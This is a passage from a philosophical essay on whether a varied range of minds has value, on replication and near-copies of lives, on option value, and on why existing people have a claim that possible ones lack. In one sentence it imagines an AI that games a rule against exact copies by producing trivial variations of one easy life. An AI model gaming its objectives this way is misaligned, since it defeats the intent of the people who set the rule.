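If every life has value *v*, both options are worth *N* × *v*. Copying one scan is probably cheaper than making *N* scans, so we should choose the Alices. Kent identifies two intuitions against this. "Replication inferiority" is the idea that *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people. "Replication futility" is the stronger idea that *N* Alices are worth no more than one.

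We can defend futility in two ways. We can grant that the runs are separate lives but hold that repeating a life adds nothing to the universe's value. Or we can deny that they are separate lives. If consciousness depends only on how information is processed, perhaps identical processing produces one set of experiences, however many machines carry it out. Kent points out that even counting the machines is hard, since we could regard a single computer as several by mentally dividing each of its wires. He also thinks Derek Parfit leaned towards futility, since Parfit thought that splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival.

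Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion different people would be better than a billion Alices, but this intuition is harder to explain than it looks. Repetition doesn't dull anyone's enjoyment here, as it does when we eat an eleventh orange, because no Alice remembers an earlier life and nobody outside meets the Alices. Kent suggests that fairness may be part of the reason, because it seems unjust to give Alice every life and the others none. That would explain the preference without giving any value to variety. In Livermore's colonies, however, each twin is a separate person with one life, so this unfairness doesn't arise.

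Forethought's draft compares copies of lives with copies of other things. Michelangelo's original *David* seems to have had more value than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. The draft also calls it a tremendous loss if a wonderful moment never happens because the world endlessly repeats a slightly better one. A reader's reply to Forethought suggests that the feeling of loss may come from the instrumental value of new experiences. Kent's sealed emulations are a better test, because nobody outside them could learn from the variety.

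Kent next supposes that each copy has a tiny glitch, such as one pixel of Alice's visual field briefly changing shade. A difference that small should hardly affect the value of a life, or of a group of lives. So if a thousand identical Alices are worth about as much as one, a thousand almost identical Alices are too. Without this step, the principle would be easy to evade. Kent imagines an artificial intelligence that tries to create as many valuable lives as possible under a rule that excludes only exact copies. It would probably make trivial variations on one life that is easy to create.

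The step is less secure under the second defence of futility. If exact copies add nothing because they are literally the same life, a glitch might turn one life into two, and the value could jump. Someone who thinks repeated lives are separate but redundant has no such reason to expect a jump.

Finally, Kent argues that large enough populations must contain near-copies if the space of possible lives is "compact". Roughly, this means that for any degree of similarity we choose, we can cover the space with a finite number of regions in which any two lives are at least that similar. If a million regions are enough, at least two lives in a population of a million and one must share a region. Kent doesn't insist on this, since the space may not be compact, or the population required may be larger than the reachable universe could hold.

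Even in a compact space, Weitzman's index can keep growing as near-copies accumulate. If lives are points on a square with sides of length 1, a hundred evenly spaced lives score at least 11, and ten thousand score at least 101, although each of the ten thousand is very close to its neighbours. Forethought's approach caps the value instead. In its simplest version, a region of the space with *x* units of well-being contributes *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit contributes 0.5, three units contribute 0.75, and no amount of well-being brings the contribution to 1. Anyone who accepts replication futility for near-copies should probably want a cap like this.

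Kent warns against using any of this to rank people alive today. If similarity can reduce the value of a group of lives, someone can claim that a group they dislike is "all the same". He suggests that any sensible measure might treat the distance between any two existing humans as infinite for practical purposes, so that replication arguments wouldn't apply to them. But in Weitzman's index, this would make every death an infinite loss of range, and the index could no longer compare futures in which different numbers of people die. The proposal works better as a rule against applying the measure to existing people than as a distance used in the index.

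### Well-being, suffering and equal treatment

Valuing variety conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Ann and Ben could lead very different lives, both at welfare level 10, or almost identical lives, both at level 11. The second outcome is better for both and affects nobody else, but a heteric welfarist may have to say the first is better overall.

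Livermore accepts that an outcome can be better for everyone and still be worse overall, because variety would be only a tiebreaker if it could never outweigh even the smallest gain in well-being. He keeps a weaker principle, on which an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better as long as diversity stays the same. Forethought's draft takes a similar position and compares variety to the natural environment. Anyone who thinks nature has final value already believes that a change could be slightly better for everyone and still make the world worse. The comparison shows that the position is coherent, but it won't persuade someone with a person-affecting view, who will ask whom the more varied outcome is better for. Ann and Ben would both give up well-being for a pattern that benefits neither of them.

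Suffering raises a different problem, because agony can be as unusual as joy. If rarity were all that mattered, turning a man's pleasant, ordinary life into a unique torment might improve the world. Livermore therefore counts variety only among good experiences, and counts suffering the same whether it is common or rare. One objection is that this treats good and bad experiences differently for no reason. He replies that nobody has shown that equal treatment should be the default. After all, we try to increase good experiences and reduce bad ones.

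Forethought's draft treats good and bad experiences symmetrically by default, so near-copies of a terrible experience add less and less to the badness of the world. The millionth identical torture victim would then matter much less than the first, although she suffers just as much. Forethought concedes that the draft's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept. Livermore's version handles this case better. Because he adds the value of variety to the total, his version can also count a happy copy's well-being in full. Some worries about suffering remain, however. *The Reified Referent*, a critique of the Saturation View, suggests that valuing variety can lead towards a wider range of good and bad feelings, and away from stability and tranquillity. People trying to create new kinds of joy may also create new kinds of misery, even if their theory doesn't count that misery as valuable.

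The conflict with equal treatment is clearest in Livermore's case of the Lifesaving Medicine. There is only enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Valuing variety favours saving the small group. Livermore considers whether people might agree to such a policy as a kind of insurance, before knowing which group they would belong to. But it makes sense to insure against being badly off, and people with rare experiences may be rich and powerful. He concludes that equal respect may matter enough here for us to ignore variety altogether.

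His second case replaces the medicine with a scarce fertility treatment. Variety again favours the small group, but now the choice mainly affects who will come into existence. Livermore thinks variety might be the stronger consideration in cases like this, where existing people are affected less severely. Couples in the larger group who go without treatment lose something they may want very badly, but they don't lose their lives, and no possible child has a complaint about being passed over. The two cases suggest that variety matters more in deciding whom to create than in deciding whom to save.

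### Setting a rate of exchange

A later rule of Weitzman's shows how variety might be combined with other values. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) describes his version of Noah, who has limited room and needs to rank the species. Each species gets a priority of

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

where *D* is its distinctiveness, *U* is its value apart from that (goats are useful and pandas are cute), Δ*P* is how much a place on the ark improves its chance of survival, and *C* is the cost of the place. A very distinctive species can therefore lose to an ordinary one that is more useful or cheaper to save. But adding *D* to *U* requires a common unit, and Noah has to choose it.

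We can apply the same idea to the five futures. Let *B* be total well-being, and let *k* be the amount of well-being that one point on the index is worth. Continuation is then worth *B* + 8*k* and Wider replacement *B* + 15*k*. The original stipulations make *B* the same in both, so Wider replacement ranks higher for any *k* above zero, however small. This is because the sum treats the newcomers as fully making up for the deaths of the eight billion.

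Suppose that ending an existing life early causes a loss *L* that no newcomer can make up for. Wider replacement then comes out ahead only if 7*k* is greater than eight billion times *L*, so *k* must be more than about 1.14 billion times *L*. Humans and cats are two points apart in the example, so half the difference between a human and a cat would have to outweigh the irreplaceable loss from ending more than a billion lives early. Addition avoids this problem because it scores higher than Continuation on range without ending anyone's life early.

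The rate need not be constant. Livermore imagines a small world of a hundred thousand people whose lives are extremely varied but barely worth living. If variety counts for enough, this world could be better than one of the same size where everyone has a very fulfilling life. He replies that a small population can contain only so much variety, so the first world might never have enough to be better. He also suggests that each further loss of variety might take a larger increase in population to offset, and that below some minimum level of variety no population would be large enough. On that view, the first few kinds of mind matter a great deal and later ones matter less, so *k* would be smaller in a world that already had many kinds.

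Livermore leaves the rate open, and the index can't determine it. Doubling all the distances would double every score without changing the minds, so *k* would have to be halved to keep the same verdicts.

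## Does a possibility count if no mind ever realises it?

Weitzman's index scores the kinds of mind that exist, but the range view can also cover the kinds that could exist. Someone who holds that version would object to a permanent ban on new kinds of mind even if nobody planned to create one.

Two imaginary worlds, Open and Closed, contain the same minds, all equally well off. In Open, people know how to create a thousand new kinds of mind and are free to do so. In Closed, a fire destroyed the only records of how to create them, and nobody will ever be able to work it out again. The actual range, meaning the kinds of mind that exist at some point in history, is so far the same in both worlds. The possible range, meaning the kinds that someone could still create, is much wider in Open.

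The obvious reason to think Open is better now is that its people may go on to create some of those kinds, but then the possibility matters because of the actual minds it may lead to. People might also like having the options. Livermore discusses a similar preference, for a world with more lifestyles available, and counts its satisfaction as part of well-being. To see whether a possibility matters in itself, we must remove both reasons. Suppose the people of Open never use their knowledge, and the people of Closed wrongly believe they still have theirs.

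On heteric welfarism, where only experience counts, the two worlds then seem equally good. Livermore doesn't discuss this case, but he sees no moral difference even between G. E. Moore's two uninhabited worlds, one exceedingly beautiful and the other as ugly as anyone can imagine. A kind of mind that never exists has no experiences, so it should make no difference either.

Even if the two histories turn out equally good, that doesn't settle which world is better now, while nobody knows what will happen. Open may still have better prospects than Closed. Similarly, a climber who never slips would have had the same climb without a rope, but she had good reason to want one when she set off.

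### Ranking sets of options

Economists who study freedom of choice have asked a similar question about individuals. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one case it is the only career open to her, and in another she picks it from many. Economists usually value a set of options by its best member, which makes the two cases equal. Anyone who thinks the second is better has to find some value in the careers Jill doesn't choose.

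Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer, whatever the chooser prefers:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options together offer more freedom than either alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged.

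The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by the number of options they contain. The first axiom makes {*a*} and {*b*} equal. The third then makes {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} equal, so swapping one option for another makes no difference. The second ranks {*a*, *b*} above {*a*}, and adding *c* to both preserves that order, so {*a*, *b*, *c*} ranks above {*a*, *c*}. Three options therefore rank above two, and the same steps work for larger sets.

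Pattanaik and Xu thought this counting rule so naive that one of its axioms should be dropped. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, repeats their example. A train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so adding a red car to each should leave them equal. But a train and a red car clearly offer more choice than two cars of different colours. Applied to minds, the rule would give a laboratory a million options if it could make a million minds that differ only in how they remember a shade of green.

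The theorem's second axiom, which simply assumes that an extra option adds freedom, matters more for Open and Closed. Foster shows that if we weaken it to say that an extra option never reduces freedom, one other ranking also satisfies the axioms, on which every set offers the same amount of freedom. So a sceptic who thinks unused options are worthless can reject the strict second axiom and accept the rest of the theorem. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, also say that measuring a set's diversity doesn't show that diversity is desirable.

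The problem of near-identical options is easier to fix. One approach sorts options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counts the smallest number of groups needed to include every option. The two cars then count as one option. But this approach doesn't measure degrees of similarity, so, as van Hees points out, it implies that a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

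Using degrees of similarity is harder than it sounds. Van Hees considers a rule for comparing two sets when the same new option is added to both. If the sets were equal, the one whose nearest member is further from the new option moves ahead. If one set was already ahead, it stays ahead as long as its nearest member is at least as far from the new option as the other set's is. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and that {1} and {4} are equal. Adding three weeks to each puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. Adding two weeks then keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}, because the nearest member of each set differs from two weeks by one week. But if we add two weeks first and three weeks second, the same reasoning puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}.

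The weighted attributes in Nehring and Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) avoid the contradiction. If the attributes are "at least two weeks", "at least three", "at least four", "at most one", "at most two" and "at most three", each with a weight of 1, then {1, 3} scores 5 and {3, 4} scores 4. Adding a two-week holiday adds nothing to the first set, which already has all the attributes of a two-week holiday, and adds 1 to the second. Both sets then score 5, whichever holiday we add first.

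The method also works for the train and the cars. If "rail" and "road" each have a weight of 5, and each vehicle gets 1 for its unique features, the train and the blue car each score 6 alone. Adding the red car raises the train's set to 12 but the blue car's to only 7. The first two axioms still hold, and the third fails, as it should.

### From one chooser to a world

The lesson about similarity also applies to possible minds. One can measure the possible range by listing the kinds of minds that people could create and weighing their attributes, so that near-copies add very little. The reasons for valuing the options apply less well to possible minds.

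Jill has a complaint if other people strike careers off her list because they think those careers are unsuitable for women. Nobody is in her position when a possible kind of mind never comes into existence. A merely possible mind has no plans to frustrate and no experiences to miss, so it loses nothing by not existing. The people of Closed may have lost the freedom to create new minds, but that is a reason to care about the freedom of people who exist, which is a different concern from the range of minds.

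To test this, suppose everyone in both worlds has died, and Open still has a sealed vault with perfect instructions for making a thousand kinds of mind. Nobody will ever find it. It is hard to see why Open would be better than Closed. The plenitude argument doesn't help, because it is about the value of kinds that exist, and these never will. Some people may still feel that the vault improves the world, but they can't explain this by anyone's freedom or well-being.

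It also matters who makes the choice. Economists can value a set of options by its best member because they assume that the chooser will pick it. Foster notes that if Jill's mortal enemy picked for her, a longer list could only hurt her. Whoever has the power to use a world's options chooses among them. If a tyrant learns to create minds that live in constant agony, the range of possible minds gets wider, but the world's prospects get worse.

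A world can also contain many kinds of mind at once, whereas Jill needs only one career. The value of a set of possible minds therefore depends on which of them could exist together, and the best single mind may account for only a small part of that value.

### The value of waiting to learn

Foster describes another reason to value unchosen options. If Jill doesn't yet know whether she will prefer teaching or engineering, she benefits from keeping both open, although she will take only one. Foster compares this to what the economist Burton Weisbrod called "option value". This reason doesn't require possibilities to have final value, so it can apply to new kinds of mind even if the sceptic is right about the vault.

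Suppose a new kind of mind is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Creating it now has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, and never creating it is also worth 0. If people can wait, find out its value and create it only if that value is +10, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. People in Open can do this, but nobody in Closed can ever create the mind, so Open is better now by 5. This is true even if the value turns out to be −10, in which case the people of Open never create the mind and the two worlds have the same history.

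The gain from waiting depends on the details:

| Case | Create now | Wait, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Worth +10 or −10, and people learn which | 0 | 5 |
| Worth +10 or +2, and people learn which | 6 | 6 |
| Worth +10 or −10, but the test is right only 80 per cent of the time | 0 | 3 |
| Worth +10 or −10, people learn which, but the delay costs 6 | 0 | −1 |

In the second case, people would create the mind whatever they learned, so learning adds no value. In the last case, the delay loses more value than the information adds. The calculations also hold only if the decision-maker wants a good outcome. If the decision-maker would create the mind only if it was going to suffer, the option is worth −5.

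Option value also explains why near-copies should count for little. Suppose there are two possible new kinds of mind, each equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and room for at most one. If the two are very different and their prospects are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is good, so having both options is worth 7.5. If they are near-copies, they will be good or bad together, so having both is worth 5, the same as having one. Foster notes that when every possible ordering of preferences is equally likely, averaging over them can lead back to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Counting may suit a chooser who knows nothing about the options, but people usually know that similar minds will have similar lives. Nehring and Puppe say that their attribute model can also be read in terms of option value.

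Waiting is valuable here because creating a mind is hard to undo. People who regret creating a conscious population can reverse the decision only by ending those lives or waiting for the population to die out. Choosing Continuation leaves Addition available for later, as long as people keep the knowledge and freedom to create new minds, but choosing Addition rules out Continuation. Someone who cares about the actual range of minds has a reason to choose Addition now, but a stronger reason to wait if the new minds are as uncertain as the one in the example.

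How long she should wait depends on how people learn. Bostrom suggests that people may need to explore carefully and incrementally to understand what posthuman life would involve. If so, they can't find out everything by thinking, and they might learn more by creating a few minds of a new kind than from another century of argument. That would still be irreversible for those minds, but it would commit the world to much less.

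### Closing possibilities by ending a population

The same reasoning applies to ending existing populations. If humanity died out tomorrow and left no successors, nobody on Earth could create new kinds of mind, and Bostrom's explorers would never set out. Someone who cared only about the range of minds would therefore have a very strong reason to prevent human extinction today. But this reason depends on humans' ability to create new kinds of mind, so it disappears once other minds can create them equally well.

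In Wider replacement and Gradual succession, we can assume that the successors are able to create new kinds of mind. But they might not be able to bring back humanity, or whatever humans would have become. Suppose a continuing human population will turn out to be worth either 10 more or 10 less than whatever the successors would do with the same resources. By the same calculation as before, ending humanity now gives up an option worth 5.

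In Wider replacement, this option disappears in a single day. In Gradual succession, people can change their minds for as long as some of them are young enough to have children, which gives them several decades to learn how the new minds are doing.

Nehring and Puppe's work on endangered species suggests a more detailed way to estimate what would be lost. To find the expected gain from saving a species, multiply the weight of each of its attributes by the chance that nothing else alive will have that attribute, then add the results. Suppose human music and human childhood each have a weight of 10. If there is a 10 per cent chance that no other mind will have anything like our music, and a 90 per cent chance that none will have anything like our childhood, saving humanity adds 1 for music and 9 for childhood.

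These chances can change. Nehring and Puppe compare a rhinoceros species whose relatives are all endangered with a unique local species that has many fairly distant relatives. Saving the local species brings more benefit at first, but the benefit of saving the rhinoceros grows as its relatives become more likely to die out. Saving the rhinoceros is therefore the better choice unless one heavily discounts the future. Humans could be in the rhinoceros's position if their successors started out with human languages and music but slowly lost interest in them. The case for having kept some humans would then get stronger with time.

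Even so, option value gives a rather limited reason to preserve humanity. If people learn that the human future is worth 10 less than the alternative, then by the same calculation that gave them reason to wait, they should now let humanity end. Keeping the option open also takes far fewer than eight billion people. A few thousand could be enough, and perhaps a store of frozen embryos could too, as long as somebody would be there to raise the children. In Like-for-like replacement, the newcomers can do everything the dead could have done, so no kind of mind becomes unavailable. Concern for the possible range therefore gives no objection to killing everyone and replacing them with similar people.

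There is also less reason to keep a living population if the successors could recreate humans from records. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the records will survive, the technology will work and the successors will be willing to use it if human life turns out to be worth having, all three together. The records then preserve 4.5 of the option's value of 5, and a living population adds only 0.5. If the records were certain to work, a living population would add nothing to the option's value.

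Present technology is nowhere near that. Livermore notes that it may be impossible to reconstruct the genomes of extinct species, though scientists could perhaps create new species that closely resemble them. Recreating humans would be harder still, because a genome doesn't contain a language or a way of bringing up children. The successors would also need records of human culture, and the first children would have no human adults to learn from. Until someone shows that all this works, there is a good reason to keep some humans alive. But a baby grown from a stored genome would be a new person, so even a perfect archive would not bring any of the eight billion back to life.

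## What gives an existing conscious life a claim that a possible one lacks?

A baby grown from a stored genome would be as conscious as anyone who had died, and her life could be just as long and happy. This is a difficulty for the preservation view. If being conscious is enough to give a life final value, a newly created life has that value too, so the value alone gives no reason to prefer the lives already under way.

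Valuing conscious life for its own sake may even favour the newcomers. Suppose every conscious life adds a value of *c* to the world, on top of the well-being it contains. In Continuation, the eight billion people alive now add 8 billion × *c*. In Like-for-like replacement, they add the same amount, because short lives are still conscious lives, and the eight billion newcomers add as much again. If the value belongs to each year of consciousness instead, the two futures are equal, since the newcomers live as many years as the dead have lost. Defenders of the preservation view therefore need a further premise, which might appeal to what the dead lose, the difference between a person and the good things in her life, human dignity, or a reason for keeping valuable things that already exist.

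### Consciousness and the one who is conscious

The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything good and bad in a person's experience, what remains is "emphatically positive". Lee (2018) calls this the positive view and argues against it in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*. On his neutral view, consciousness makes good and bad experiences possible but has no final value of its own.

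Lee compares two worlds with one creature each. The first creature has only a faint experience of brightness, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The second spends its whole existence in dreamless sleep. Lee finds it hard to see why the first world would be better. He then replaces the brightness with mild pain. If consciousness had more than a trivial value, the world with nothing but mild pain could be better than the sleeper's world, which he finds implausible. Someone who thinks consciousness has positive value can reply that this value is so small that the faintest pain outweighs it, but then the value hardly matters. She can also reply that the value grows with how conscious a creature is, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Lee accepts that people's intuitions about these cases differ.

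Whoever is right, the answer applies equally to existing lives and new ones. Lee treats properties, such as being in pleasure, as the main bearers of value, and a new individual can have any of those properties. A defender of the preservation view therefore has to look to the kinds of value Lee sets aside, which involve respect or rights.

In *The Value of Consciousness*, Kriegel suggests that to call consciousness valuable is to say that whatever is conscious has a certain value because it is conscious, which places the value in the conscious individual. He also distinguishes what makes a life good for the one who lives it from what makes a being someone we owe respect. Shepherd argues more cautiously, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, that the value of consciousness explains a being's moral status only in part.

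Kriegel adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert. A deity offers to satisfy most of your desires if you undergo a procedure that leaves your behaviour unchanged but permanently removes your consciousness. Kriegel thinks that accepting would end your life in every sense that matters to you. In a second version, someone also kills you a week later and replaces you with an equally unconscious duplicate. Kriegel sees no reason to like this version any less, because once your consciousness has gone, nobody is left who could lose anything by being replaced.

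### What the dead lose

On the deprivation account, which Nagel made famous, death is bad for someone because it takes away good life that she would otherwise have had. Her loss is the difference in value between her whole life if she goes on living and her whole life if she dies now. If a woman of forty would have had another forty years, each worth 10 units of well-being, she loses 400 units.

Only an existing person can lose her future. As Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, many philosophers accept that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been no one for whom that was worse.

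That shows who loses, but not that a loss matters more than an equally large benefit to a newcomer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends this further claim by comparing two choices. In the first, you can save a sixty-year-old stranger, who will then live to eighty. In the second, someone who will die at sixty is about to come into existence, and you can arrange for a different person, who will live to eighty, to exist instead. Both choices add twenty good years to the world and require the same sacrifice from you. McMahan expects most people to think the reason to save the stranger is stronger, because only the stranger would be worse off if you did nothing. Derek Parfit disagreed, holding that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for anyone.

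The deprivation account also implies, oddly, that death is worst for a victim who has only just begun to exist, so dying would be a greater misfortune for a fetus than for a twelve-year-old. McMahan avoids this by discounting the loss when the victim has only weak ties to her future. These ties include memories, intentions that she later carries out, and lasting traits of character. Continuing consciousness alone counts for a little, since someone who knew that all her memories were about to disappear could still reasonably fear being tortured afterwards.

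McMahan calls the result an account of "time-relative interests", because the strength of an interest depends on when someone has it. He gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them. With invented figures for the strength of the ties:

| Age at death | Well-being lost | Strength of ties to that future | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
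| 20 | 600 | 0.6 | 360 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |

The plain deprivation account covers every conscious being with good life ahead of it. McMahan's version also covers all these beings, but to very different degrees, so a mouse that remembers little and plans nothing has only a weak interest in living through next month. McMahan also thinks that the death of an early fetus is much like its never having existed, so existence alone is not enough for the special claim. On his account, an existing life has that claim only to the extent that whoever lives it already has a stake in the future.

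Both versions give reasons to prolong life as well as reasons not to end it, since the woman of forty loses the same years whether a murderer or a burst of radiation kills her. They explain less well why killing is wrong. Killing a man who will certainly die tomorrow deprives him of almost nothing, yet McMahan thinks it would be seriously wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person, a reason that does not depend on how much he loses.

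Injuries before birth are the hardest case for time-relative interests. In one of McMahan's examples, a pregnant woman injures her fetus for a minor benefit to herself, and her child has a life worth 1,000 instead of 1,300. Another woman, for an equally minor benefit, has doctors implant an embryo whose life will be worth 1,000 instead of one whose life would be worth 1,300. The fetus has hardly any ties to its future, and the injury changes the child's life so much that the child may later have no reason to regret it. McMahan therefore finds no significant difference between the two acts.

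But most people are sure that injuring the fetus is seriously wrong. McMahan concludes that creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one must also be more seriously wrong than we usually think. This is awkward for the preservation view, because an account that explains why an adult's death matters so much also implies that the choice of which new people to create matters more.

McMahan adds that existing people seem to have much weaker priority over possible people when suffering is at stake rather than benefits. Sparing an existing person years of agony may be only slightly more important than ensuring that a new person who would not suffer such agony exists instead of one who would. So even if the eight billion have a special claim to go on living, the suffering of any new minds could count almost as much as theirs.

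### People as containers

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarians treat individuals as receptacles for value. On their view, he said, individuals are like cups that hold sweet or bitter liquid. If only the liquid matters, nobody should mind when one cup breaks, as long as someone pours the same amount into another.

Nebel traces the mistake to thinking of goodness as something like mass. If we swap one three-gram object for another, no mass is lost. If goodness works the same way, swapping one person for an equally happy person loses no goodness, and swapping her for a happier one is a gain. Nebel thinks this view is wrong because there are at least two kinds of value. One is the status of a being who is worth caring about for her own sake. The other is what is good for her, which belongs to her alone, so a benefit to someone else can't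 restore it.

On Nebel's account, we have reason to preserve a being of this status when, and because, continuing to exist would be good for it. This explains why we have no matching reason to create newcomers. We promote what is good for people because we care about them, and we can't make things better for someone by creating her. Once newcomers exist, they have the same status and protection, so if someone had already carried out Like-for-like replacement, killing the newcomers would be just as wrong.

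Regan proposed instead that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. Such a being perceives, remembers, has desires and a sense of the future, and can fare well or badly. He was confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify, so his view covers many beings that are not persons, though perhaps not every conscious creature. Nebel leaves open whether only people and other sentient beings have the relevant status, but he is inclined to include artworks, friendships and ecosystems.

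The two accounts also require different things of us. Regan's theory of rights forbids killing one individual to benefit others but gives us a more limited duty to help. He thought we owe help to victims of injustice, and that a sheep attacked by a wolf is not such a victim. Nebel's principle gives us a reason to prolong any life of the right status for as long as continuing to live is good for the one living it.

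A utilitarian can reply that she doesn't see people as mere containers for happiness. She wants people to be happy because it is good for them, cares about each person's happiness separately, and would grieve for the eight billion even if replacing them were the right choice. Nebel's example of money helps to show that this reply has substance. If you pick up someone's ten-dollar bill and one of your own blows into his hands, neither of you has anything to regret, whereas a person's death is always regrettable, even when it saves five others. But a regrettable choice can still be right. The utilitarian can accept that nothing makes up for the victim's loss and still say that enough good for others outweighs it. Saying that people are more than containers therefore doesn't rule out the exchange. To do that, Regan needs rights, and Nebel needs the claim that creating someone doesn't benefit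 her in the way that saving her would.

### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant drew a distinction that seems to rule out any exchange of one life for another. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a thing above all price has dignity. If a person has dignity, then by definition no equivalent can replace them.

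But the newcomers would have dignity too, so why don't eight billion of them balance the eight billion dead? The philosopher J. David Velleman has developed Kant's distinction in a way that answers this. We give a sick child medicine because it is good for her, but we care about what is good for her only because she matters. The fitting response to her value is to respect or love her, not to produce more people with the same value. When Kantians call her an end, they mean that we act for her sake, not that she is a result to bring about. Her dignity therefore gives nobody a reason to create a second child, let alone to replace her with one.

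A man who argues that he may end his life because he would be better off dead is appealing to his own good. Velleman replies that this good matters only because the man himself matters, and that he would be trading himself for a benefit, much as a murderer trades someone else. Velleman allows that death may be justified when a person can no longer live with dignity, for example when he is in unbearable pain. On this view, dignity forbids some deaths that would benefit the person who dies, but it doesn't require him to live as long as possible.

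Kant attributed dignity to rational beings who can set their own ends, which would exclude mice and possibly infants. Kriegel argues that dignity depends on consciousness, so all conscious animals have it. If an unconscious machine couldn't be rational in Kant's sense, then rationality already requires consciousness. If it could, we would feel no more need to treat it as an end than we do a robot vacuum cleaner. This argument makes it plausible that a being without consciousness has no dignity, though people who think non-conscious minds matter morally would dispute that. It doesn't show that consciousness is enough for dignity. Kriegel himself thinks Kant would have required both consciousness and the capacity to set ends, which would still exclude mice.

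Killing is the clearest violation of dignity. In Like-for-like replacement, the killers act as though each victim had an equivalent, which is the attitude Kant condemned. No such attitude is involved when a burst of radiation kills people. Kantians recognise a duty to help others, so people would have a reason to build a shield if they could, but that duty leaves them a lot of room to decide how much to do.

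Kriegel thinks we should produce as much good experience and prevent as much bad experience as possible, while treating every conscious creature as an end. That constraint plainly rules out killing the eight billion people alive today to make room for happier minds. But when nobody treats anyone as a mere means, his principle favours whichever future contains the best balance of experience, and gives existing people no extra weight.

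Taken literally, the idea that a life is above all price is also very hard to live by. Every society builds roads knowing that people will die on them, and funds museums with money that could have paid for ambulances. If no amount of anything with a price could outweigh a life, these choices would all be wrong. A Kantian can answer that dignity governs how we treat particular people and doesn't require us to minimise deaths. That is reasonable, but it means that dignity, though a strong objection to killing people, gives little guidance on how much a society should give up to keep them alive.

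### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. In a passage that Nebel quotes, he imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. That person treats the original as a mere vessel of beauty, when they should care about the statue itself.

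This protection has the widest scope. It covers every conscious being whose life has final value, along with statues and Oxford colleges. If kinds of mind have final value, it covers existing kinds too, so even someone who cares mostly about the range of minds could use it to argue for preserving humanity. It gives a reason to maintain things as well as not to destroy them. Cohen made an exception for things like bonfires and shooting stars, which disappear by nature, and someone who thinks a human life has a natural span might make the same exception for very old people.

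Caring about particular things doesn't by itself mean favouring the ones that already exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, repeats Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who loves making new pictures and has no special interest in preserving old ones. Jill has no conservative bias, even though she cares about paintings and not about some total of beauty. Nebel adds that nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one could replace it.

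Nebel also asks what Cohen's principle implies after a replacement. If All Souls, Cohen's college, turned into a Christian rock record label, the principle would give some reason to keep the label and none to restore the college. This result is less strange when people are replaced. If someone could bring back the eight billion by killing the newcomers who replaced them, most of us would want the newcomers to live.

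Several philosophers have tried to explain the bias without relying on existence alone. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves attachment, and we can't be attached to what doesn't exist yet. That fits our feelings about the people we love, but it gives no protection to a creature that nobody values. Quigley builds on this idea, adding that a person who never accepts what she has will probably be less happy. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that a thing's history can be a source of final value, which would explain many of Cohen's examples, since a new statue has no history.

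O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, agrees that Cohen's examples don't establish his thesis, and offers a cleaner example. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to mind the ending itself, since neither history contains more of the thing. Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference could explain how reluctant we ordinarily are to replace things. That doubt seems fair, because someone indifferent to Like-for-like replacement would strike us as callous, while someone indifferent between the two histories would not.

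Cohen also declined to say how strong the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a blog post about a draft of the paper, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear that he did not think the bias was absolute.

Suppose the bias is 10 per cent, so that we should keep an existing thing unless its replacement is more than a tenth better. If each of the eight billion people alive has a future worth 400, the bias would rule out replacing them with newcomers whose futures are worth 420, but not 480. That may be a sensible policy for statues, but hardly anyone would accept killing all of humanity to make way for lives a fifth better.

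The same bias is a much greater obstacle to replacing people for the sake of variety. If the bias takes the place of the irreplaceable loss *L* in the earlier calculation for Wider replacement, and *L* is 40, each point of range would have to be worth about 46 billion units, or the entire remaining lives of some 114 million people. The obstacle is greater because a gain in well-being can recur in each of eight billion newcomers, while a new kind of mind widens the range only once.

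## Can new minds make good the loss of existing people?

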